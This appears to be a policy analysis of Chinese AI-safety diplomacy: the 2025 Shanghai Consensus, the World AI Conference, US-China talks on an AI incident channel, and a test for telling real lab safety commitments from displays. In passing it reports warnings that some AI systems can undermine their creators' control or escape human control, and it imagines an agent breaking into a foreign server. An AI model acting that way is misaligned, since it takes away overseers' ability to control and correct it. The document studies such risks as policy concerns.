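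At the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants warned in the "Shanghai Consensus" that some existing systems had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future problem. The participants also asked developers for assurances of safety and called for red lines that other countries could verify. The signatories included researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, but they signed as individuals, so neither employer took on an obligation.

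The World AI Conference started the day after that meeting ended. For the first time, one of its main sessions was about safety, and the new association organised it. The conference also released an action plan that called for more investment in safety research and for shared testing platforms whose results countries would mutually recognise. Concordia AI points out that the plan came from the conference, not directly from the central government, and that no agency was responsible for carrying it out. Zhou raised mutual recognition again in 2026, at the first meeting of the standards group he chairs.

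Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time in 2026, which made it a much stronger political signal than the previous year's. At a forum there, Zhou and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the speakers on open-weight models and self-improving AI. But discussion of loss of control had not yet made models safer in that respect. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its own tests that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold and that its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

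### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their only formal talks on AI risk under President Biden in May 2024. Later that year they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They held no further official talks on AI risk for two years after the May meeting. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue.

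The United States and China described the purpose of their AI dialogue differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of stopping powerful models from spreading to terrorists and other non-state groups. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, wanted a "race to the top" on safety. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Chinese scholars also set conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both sides to exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but said China wouldn't accept a compliance system that the United States had designed alone.

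American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States promised another exchange "by November 2026" and China promised one "in November 2026".

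Bessent was more specific before the next summit. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the agenda item most directly relevant to state-backed labs. If American officials asked how Chinese labs test their models, Beijing would have a reason to make sure there was a good answer.

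Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the regional summit that week Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", but on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump gave no details about the guardrails or when negotiations would start.

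Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It's unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due that month.

The incident channel could eventually affect labs, but it needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain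 Unclear* (2026).

If China extended such a duty to research institutes, they would have to record what their agents do and employ someone to read the records. Otherwise, they couldn't report that an agent had broken into a foreign server. Few customers would pay a research institute for this monitoring, so it would be new safety investment caused by diplomacy. State-backed institutes could ignore the duty if it covered only companies with commercial services.

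The incident channel would do less to slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation between rivals depends on each noticing when the other speeds up. The channel carries only what a government decides to tell its rival, and a government that was secretly cutting back on safety tests would have no reason to mention it.

### Whether Beijing wants safety or status

Sceptics think China joins these discussions to gain status and won't bargain in good faith. China can present itself as the responsible power without giving up much, especially while Trump is publicly rejecting global rules. State media are open about the appeal of this status. In *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), China Economic Net described the dialogue with Washington as a great-power example for the rest of the world. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the experts behind the association, also conclude that the government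 probably backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

Beijing also has other reasons to keep Washington talking. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks China needs good relations with Trump to stop further controls. A promise to cooperate on AI safety could be part of what China offers in return. China has used security talks as a bargaining tool before, suspending nuclear arms control discussions in July 2024 to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

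Many of these points apply to the United States too, as Trump's changing position on guardrails shows. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. He still sees value in talks, because they can help both governments understand the risks.

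The reply to the sceptics is that a government's actions can have effects beyond the ones it intended. If Beijing wants to be represented at international meetings on catastrophic risk, it has to give a platform to people who know the subject, many of whom are worried. Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan gained a formal role this way. They can tell officials that China must do safety research if it wants to be taken seriously abroad, which can persuade even officials who don't believe in the danger.

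There are signs that officials are listening. Singer and colleagues think a speech by Xi in 2025 may reflect the group's influence. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the World AI Conference three months later that self-improving AI could escape human control. He hadn't spoken publicly about such risks before. Zhou, another leader of the association, now chairs the national standards group, though his expertise would have made him a strong candidate anyway.

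So far the advocates have gained attention and appointments, but no known research budget. The sceptics are probably right about why Beijing supports engagement, but too quick to conclude that it has no effect. If foreigners ask to see test results, a country that wants credit for safety has to spend money instead of relying on speeches.

### Telling a real effect from a display

A commitment has a real effect if it leads a lab to do something that takes significant money or effort and that the lab would not otherwise have done. The best places to look for such changes are the lab's budget, its staffing and the tests it runs on its own models.

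| Evidence | A real effect | A display |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A published sum for frontier-risk work, higher than the year before | A new programme with no figures, or one total for everything *anquan* covers |
| Staff | New full-time researchers who stay after the summit | Existing professors with an additional title |
| Tests of its own models | Results for a named model before release, including bad ones | Results for competitors' models, or an unnamed list of good practices |

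An increase in safety work after labs sign a commitment isn't enough to show that the commitment caused it, because safety work may be growing everywhere. Suppose signatories published dangerous-capability tests for none of their main models in the year before a commitment and for 40% in the year after. If the share among developers that didn't sign rose from none to 30% over the same period, the commitment can explain about 10 percentage points of the signatories' increase. It explains less if the signatories had already planned the tests when they signed.

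Chinese state-backed labs publish too little to allow the first two rows of the table to be filled in. Shanghai AI Laboratory's work after 2024 looks like a real change in what its researchers do, but Zhou's appointment came at the same time as his public promise, so it is hard to tell which caused the change. The third row is easier to check. If the lab published hacking and self-replication results for its next InternLM model before releasing it, and soon after Chinese and American officials had compared their testing methods, engagement would be a likely cause. It would be more likely still if no new Chinese rule required the tests.
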